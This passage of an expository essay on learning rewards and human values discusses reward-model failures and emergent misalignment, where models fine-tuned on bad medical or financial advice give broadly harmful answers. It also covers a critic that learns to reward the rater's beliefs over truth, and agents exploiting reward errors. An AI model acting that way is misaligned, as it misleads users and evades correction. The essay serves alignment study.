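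The failures probably occurred because the reward model had few examples of how an agent gets from stumbling to running, which is what a beginner needs. An agent that trains for longer soon runs well, so nearly all the clips in the comparisons show good running. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find the same effect of longer training in smaller environments. The failures occurred even though the true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, which is simple by almost any measure.

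A second test used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little data from outside it. When McKinney and colleagues planned a new policy for each of 20 learned rewards, some of the new agents did much better than the originals. Almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. In the bad cases, the reward model had given a high value to a place outside that the original agent hardly visited.

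A sparsity prior would have set the reward for these unvisited squares to zero. The network in this experiment received each square as a separate input, with no information about which squares were alike, so its output for an unvisited square depended largely on its random initial weights. An agent that maximises reward will look for the largest of these accidental values. If 50 squares have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is about 2.2 on average.

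Averaging several networks reduces the problem. With five networks whose errors are independent, the largest average error in this example falls to about 1. McKinney and colleagues found that with an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original, but they warn that this may not hold for larger systems.

### Broad and narrow fine-tuning

These experiments are several years old, and they used small networks trained from scratch with simulated people. A reward model for a chatbot normally starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text, so its prior depends on what it learned from that text as well as on its architecture. Recent work on fine-tuning gives some idea of which rules such a network learns easily. That work studies models that learn to imitate example answers rather than recover a reward, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

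In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a forum post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training produces this broad behaviour when a narrow one would be enough to fit the data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

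Adding examples of good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that was bad only at medicine. The broad behaviour still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It disappeared when the share fell to a twelfth, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers did get a narrow model by directly penalising any change in its answers outside medicine, measured by KL divergence from the original model. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the network could represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training didn't find it.

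The post compares the broad and narrow solutions in two ways. Efficiency means reaching a low training loss with a small change to the model. To measure it, the researchers multiplied the learned change by various factors and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and usually with a smaller change. Stability means that the loss rises only slowly when one disturbs the solution. They replaced the learned change $x$ with

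$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$, and increased $\varepsilon$. The narrow solution got worse faster. These results held for three ways of fine-tuning, from adding a single vector to training a larger set of weights. When the researchers took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training, it reverted to the broad behaviour.

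Efficiency in this sense is related to parameter simplicity, but it measures the size of the change, not the number of parameters. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is about medicine", so it isn't surprising that it takes a smaller change. It is harder to explain why the shorter rule also fits the medical data better, since both rules call for the same answers there.

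In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests, as a possible explanation, that the narrow model sometimes fails to identify a question as medical. Training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer, so rare large mistakes can raise the average loss considerably. Suppose the broad model always gives the example answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the other 5%, where it fails to identify the question as medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but so is its average loss, at 0.33. Another commenter objects that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should hardly ever happen.

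Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for less harmful solutions by changing how the learning rate varied during training. No schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the forum post, though the search covered only one kind of change to the training. They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, although less than the worst answers did, so part of the effect may be that fine-tuning of any kind weakens earlier safety training.

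Differences in answer length can also produce misleading results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round produced broad misalignment, as expected, and about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it and protect the model against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the apparently lasting change in its values had depended largely on a superficial difference between the datasets. A reward model trained on the same pairs of answers could separate good from bad by length alone, since that rule would fit the data and be very easy to represent.

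*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested, and cites evidence that the measured rates change substantially with the choice of automated judge. That choice affects the comparison of the narrow and broad solutions less than it affects the percentages, because the comparison relies mostly on training loss. The comparison supports the modest claim that, for pretrained networks, a rule with an added condition can be much harder to reach than the same rule without it, even when people would find the condition obvious and the training data include examples that call for it.

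### Demonstrators who differ

One way to counter spurious features is to look for what stays constant across different people. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) notes that researchers usually pool demonstrations from several experts into one dataset. The reward model then learns to recognise expert behaviour in general, including habits that have nothing to do with the task.

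Suppose Ann and Ben each demonstrate how to bring coffee to an office. Ann always walks past the windows and Ben always takes the inner corridor. If nine tenths of the demonstrations are Ann's, being near a window strongly predicts expert behaviour in the pooled data, and a network may well reward it, even though it doesn't predict expert behaviour in Ben's demonstrations. Carrying a full cup predicts expert behaviour in both people's demonstrations.

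The method keeps the demonstrators' data separate and penalises rewards that rely on features like the windows. Let $O = 1$ mean that a step is of expert quality, let $E$ be the demonstrator, and let $\varphi(s,a)$ be the features that the reward uses. The goal is to find features for which

$$p\big(O = 1 \mid \varphi(s,a),\, E = e\big)$$

is the same for every demonstrator $e$. This is the principle of causal invariance, which other researchers had developed for ordinary prediction problems. The idea behind it is that a feature that really causes a step to be good will keep its relation to quality when circumstances change, and an accidental one won't.

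Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that a more obvious approach, minimising the error on whichever demonstrator the reward fits worst, can fit the reward to one unusual person's habits.

They tested their method in small environments, where they could inspect the recovered rewards directly, and in larger ones with continuous movement. In the larger environments, they changed the dynamics after learning the reward and then trained new agents. They report that agents trained on the invariant rewards earned more true reward than agents trained without the added penalty. This is a stricter test than accuracy on held-out data because the reward must work for a new agent in altered conditions.

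The benefit depends on how the demonstrators differ. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all of them are nearly optimal at the same task but have different personal preferences, though the theory also allows for differences in environment or starting point. If some demonstrators are bad at the task, there is no reason to expect the method to work. Kim and colleagues' more recent approach also learns from differences between people, and it allows for poor performance within stated limits.

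Variety helps only with features that vary. If Ann and Ben put the cup on the same white desk, the dark circle in the image is as constant as the coffee, and which one the network learns will again depend on its prior.

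## Whether human values, or a stand-in for them, are simple enough to learn

Researchers in AI alignment work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They often want a system far more capable than people to act on human values in general, rather than do a single task such as fetching coffee. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that such a system would act as programmed, which might poorly match what its makers intended, and discusses how it could learn what to value. Several arguments about whether this can work depend on how simple human values are.

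### A long list with no short rule

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a machine that must act well without further information from humans needs a reward function containing a large amount of data. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Arbital holds that no one-page Python program could encode this list, and that attempts to reduce one item to another usually fail. For example, a weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom because it makes them happier, but a powerful one would produce more happiness by making a huge number of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

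The entry divides the claim into three parts: values consist of many independent facts, no short principle generates them, and they are fragile. Fragility means that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, the missing bytes might specify that someone conscious must experience the happiness.

Most strings can't be compressed. Fewer than one in $10^{23}$ of all 1,000-byte strings has a description of 990 bytes or less. Using this as an argument against a short principle behind human values treats those values as a string drawn at random. The policy table of a person who always heads for room 417 is also a long string, but one line of reward generates it, given a floor plan and a planner. People disagree about whether something similar generates human values, so Frankena's list is better evidence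 than the count.

Arbital's claim does not cover programs that nobody could acceptably run, such as a short one that replays the whole of evolution until something like humanity appears, or "meta" solutions, such as a machine that learns values from people and asks about ambiguities. "Simple" here means that a short, practical program can specify the goal directly. Human values could still be learnable even if no such program exists.

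### From complex to hard to learn

If human values had a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) definition, then by the Occam bound, about 555,000 noiseless comparisons would be enough to predict people's judgments with an error of 1%. Three hundred people each making a hundred comparisons a day could supply them in under three weeks. The length of the definition alone would therefore not make prediction impractical, at least if computing time were unlimited.

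Arbital warns that the labelled data may not include cases that reveal all 1,000 bytes. If 50 bytes remain undetermined, $2^{400}$ definitions fit the data equally well. This is the same problem as with the shut door, and it can affect a short reward just as badly. Conversely, a long reward can be easy to learn. A sum of random weights on 20 switches has no short description, but a learner who knows that it is a sum can find every weight by turning on one switch at a time.

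That example isn't fragile either, because a learner that misses one weight loses at most that switch's contribution. If the reward instead required all 20 switches in the right position, a single mistake would lose the whole reward. So fragility depends on how the parts of a value combine, which you can't tell from the length of its definition.

Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that people underestimate how hard their concepts are to learn from examples because they underestimate how complex those concepts are. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then use the result as the values of a more intelligent machine. Yudkowsky feared that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular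 faces as smiles fits them as well as a rule that doesn't. There are $2^{65,536}$ black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and $2^{2^{65,536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and everything else, so which rule the learner picks must depend almost entirely on its inductive bias.

Yudkowsky argues that people overlook this because they use their values without noticing. Arbital likewise warns that goodness feels like a simple property. The brain may weigh dozens of considerations, but a person notices only a single verdict, that the molecular faces are obviously wrong. Some of those considerations may never have affected a label in the training data. Yudkowsky gives the example of deciding whether to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't help a machine decide, since nobody then faced the question.

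"Simple" now means easy for the learner to reach given its bias, and "learnable" means correct in situations unlike the training data. The argument shows convincingly that a learner can't get a distinction from labels if the distinction never affected them. It gives less support to the idea that complexity is the cause. "A smile on a living person's face" is only slightly longer than "a smile", and a robot that mistakes a dark circle for a cup of coffee has the same problem even though its goal is very simple.

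Yudkowsky also ridiculed the idea that a neural network could learn chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, using a neural network and a search over possible moves. But the analogy to values is limited because the rules of chess correctly label every finished game, however strange the play.

The strict version of fragility is also open to doubt. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet are still reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution. It suggests that an AI's motivations might similarly be strange but good enough. However, it also says that relying on this in systems smarter than humans is extremely dangerous.

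### Simple rewards in the brain

A more hopeful argument starts from how people acquire values. AlphaZero's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but its trained judgment of chess positions may contain millions of bits. Perhaps a newborn likewise has an innate reward function of only a few hundred lines, and learning turns it into an adult's complicated preferences. If $V$ is the adult's values, $R_0$ the innate reward, $L$ the learning algorithm and $E$ the person's experience, then

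$$K(V) \le K(R_0) + K(L) + K(E) + c.$$

Some hope that a machine with a learning algorithm and reward similar to a human's could acquire similar values. Evolution produced the human reward by crude trial and error, which suggests to some that the reward doesn't need to be very precise.

In this argument, $R_0$ is simple, and $V$ is learnable in the sense that a similar learner would develop something like it. To produce such a learner, somebody must know $R_0$ and provide suitable experience. Nobody can yet write $R_0$ down, and its being short doesn't make it easy to infer from adults, whose behaviour follows from $V$ after decades of learning. A short reward can also be fragile. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward is a tiny change to the code, but it would produce a player that tries to lose.

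*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a theory of which part of the human reward might matter. In it, the brain rewards people when they imagine others being happy and punishes them when they imagine disapproval, even if they expect nobody to find out. Psychopaths, who mostly don't seem to value social norms for their own sake, would then be people in whom the reward for approval is extremely weak. If the theory is right, weakening one component of the reward can greatly change a person's values, which is evidence against the idea that a rough copy of the reward would be enough. The essay adds that no one knows how to give an AI a similar reward.

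Experience could shape human values more than innate reward does. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander imagines a small child whose parents punish him for trying to steal a cookie. The child could learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Because he gets caught even when he expects not to, he learns "never steal" and keeps that rule for life. Yudkowsky replies that the Soviets had the same view of psychology and failed to create a New Soviet Human. That failure is some evidence that upbringing can't instil just any values, but it is little evidence about how long a description of the innate reward would be.

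Another version of the argument is that people can only care about things they can think about, so their values can't be more complicated than human thought. A learner with similar cognitive biases should then learn those values easily. The premise sounds plausible, but it sets only a very loose limit on complexity, because a brain can hold far more than 1,000 bytes. The argument also depends on the machine sharing the brain's biases, since values that are simple for a human brain might otherwise be hard for a machine to learn.

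### Why a capable agent may need a learned reward

Even a goal much simpler than human values may be impossible to program by hand. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. If the reward function counts paperclips in the camera image, those out of view earn no reward, so the machine has a reason to stare at paperclips instead of making more. If it counts them in the machine's internal description of the world, the designer must know in advance how the machine will represent a paperclip, and the code may break when the machine learns a better representation.

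A capable agent in an open environment will probably need a reward model trained on examples, whether or not human values are complex. Even a reward function that counts paperclips has a short description only if the machine already has the concept of a paperclip.

The need to learn the reward doesn't show that it can be learned well enough. Some are optimistic that it can, because a reward model that uses the same kind of network as the rest of the system should generalise about as well as the system's other abilities. But the agents that learned to spin their arms did so even though their reward model was accurate on new examples.

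Errors in beliefs and errors in rewards are also corrected differently. A machine that wrongly predicts where a ball will land can detect the error by observing the landing. But if it overrates spinning its arm, no observation of the environment reveals the mistake, which remains until a person labels an example. With enough labels, training can correct a reward as strongly as a belief, but only in situations that people have seen and judged correctly.

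### Predicting human values and extracting them

Better prediction doesn't remove this difficulty. *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, describes a hypothetical model that simulates every molecule in a group of humans. The model could predict anything those people would say or do, so in one sense it contains all the information about their values. But someone who wanted to use those values as a reward would still have to locate them in the simulation.

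Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour wouldn't single out her reward. Text provides another kind of evidence, since people write about their mistakes and regrets as well as their choices. A language model trained on that text may learn which choices people regard as mistakes. Using this to infer a reward also requires assuming that what people say about their values is a good guide to those values.

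A reward function can now be a very short program that asks a language model how good an outcome is and returns its answer. The program is short only because its length doesn't include the language model, so its shortness doesn't show that large language models have made human values much easier to specify, as some people conclude. A program that calls a random telephone number and asks whoever answers would also be short. A language model is in some ways a better source than a random stranger, because it is easy to consult and can read a long description of a plan. But the reward function is useful only if the model's answers stay reliable when a capable planner searches for outcomes that score highly.

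### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect that values will be easy to find inside a trained network. A natural abstraction is a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. In Wentworth's main example, "tree", the exact position of each molecule has almost no predictable effect on anything distant, but we may learn something about other trees from the tree's height and species. A system with limited capacity can predict better if it uses such summaries, so many kinds of learner should arrive at similar ones. Wentworth points out that networks trained for prediction often represent trees in very accessible ways, such as by the activity of one neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons.

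If human values had such a representation, a pointer to them could be short. Naming one of a million concepts in a network takes 20 bits. By the Occam bound, about 1,700 noiseless comparisons are then enough for an error of 1%, compared with 555,000 for the 1,000-byte definition. In this argument, "simple" means that $K(V \mid M)$ is small, where $M$ is the network's model of the world, and "learnable" means that a modest amount of feedback can select the right concept. *Convergence of abstractions* similarly proposes building a fairly simple optimiser around a world model's representation of human values, but calls this far from sufficient for building a safe superintelligence.

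A short pointer isn't enough because rival concepts have short pointers too. "What people approve of" and "what gets a high score from the raters" may also take 20 bits. A better world model shortens all these descriptions together, so what matters is the difference

$$K(V \mid M) - K(V' \mid M)$$

for each rival $V'$ that fits the feedback. If the rival fits better, even a difference in favour of $V$ will eventually stop helping.

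*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses honesty as an example. Suppose a chatbot has a separate critic, a network that predicts how much reward a human rater will give each answer. The critic can read the chatbot's internal model, which represents both what is true and what the rater believes. It could learn to value answers that match the truth or answers that match the rater's beliefs. These two rules are about equally simple, but the second predicts the reward better whenever the rater is wrong. If she is wrong about 5% of statements, 59 random answers give a 95% chance of at least one rating that counts against honesty. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the critic less likely to learn to value honesty. The essay notes that current language models differ from this example because they start from human text and have no separate critic.

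Wentworth recognises the same problem, because any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values. His route to success requires data good enough to lead the learner to its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for it to work out how the labels were produced. He admits that there may be no such dataset. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that training would use that representation if it existed. He therefore gave the whole route about a 10% chance of working. He has since narrowed the claim about representation, and now holds that the things people value are natural abstractions but is agnostic about whether the values themselves are.

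That distinction is close to the centre of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that they differ mainly over how long a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI's internal language would be. If the translation is short, many alignment proposals might work. If it is very long, they would need extreme precision, and in the worst case the translation wouldn't fit in the system at all. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

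In his reply, Yudkowsky accepts part of the hypothesis. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of electrons, but he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He calls human values "heavily reflective concepts" of this sort. One could answer that a system that predicts people well has to model what they find easy or pleasant, even if it finds nothing easy or pleasant itself. This is a better argument that the system can predict people than that its designers can extract what it has learned, since it could represent these facts in a form they can't find or use.

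Yudkowsky adds that even with a short translation, there would still be the problem of making the system pursue what the translation points to, and he guesses that more of the disagreement is about that problem. But Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either. He hopes instead that other methods will work, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a new target.

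### Empowerment as a shorter target

If values are hard to specify, a machine could instead try to leave people able to pursue whatever they value. One formal version uses empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment in state $s$ over $n$ steps is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n \mid s),$$

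where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are her actions and $s_n$ is the state they lead to. The mutual information $I$ measures how many bits the final state reveals about her actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing them. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach in $n$ steps. The table gives the values in bits for the three-room building.

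| Her room | Door shut, one step | Door open, one step | Door open, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |

A machine that maximises her two-step empowerment opens the door and has no reason to move her. The formula contains no reward, so the machine doesn't need to know what C is worth to her, which every method of learning from behaviour has failed to determine with the door shut. Once the door is open, she can go to C herself if it is worth 5 to her, or stay away if it is worth −5.

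Advocates argue that empowerment is a good substitute for unknown values because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more options. "Simple" here means the formula is short, and "learnable" means the machine can serve people well without learning their values. But being useful for most goals doesn't guarantee low regret for a particular one. With a one-step horizon, the machine tries to keep the person in B, where she has the most options. If her true reward is one point for each step in A, she loses 9 points by staying in B. People also value some things that reduce their options, such as keeping a promise or raising a child.

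To use the formula, the machine must still learn the transition function, including how the machine itself will respond to her, and which physical events count as her actions. In the building example, "stay" and "move" are given, but in the real world a machine would have to distinguish her decisions from her reflexes and from anything another machine made her do.

Someone also has to decide which differences between final states count. Suppose that C contains a dial, which she can set to any of 10,000 positions in one step. If the state includes the dial's position, her one-step empowerment in C rises from 1 bit to about 13.3, and the machine's objective is highest when she is beside the dial. The designer can fix this by leaving the dial out of the state, but has to know that nobody cares about its position. A musical instrument's settings should be included, because people do care about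 those. So however short the formula is, the designer needs to know what people value to choose the states.

The formula also doesn't account for what she knows. If the machine locks her in C with a four-digit keypad on the door, one sequence of key presses will let her out. The maximum in the formula includes that sequence whether or not she knows the code, so over enough steps it counts an escape that she would probably never find. A better definition would count only options that she can recognise and use, which requires a model of her beliefs and abilities. Estimating those from behaviour has the same problem as estimating her planner, since a person who never leaves the room may not know the code or may like it there.
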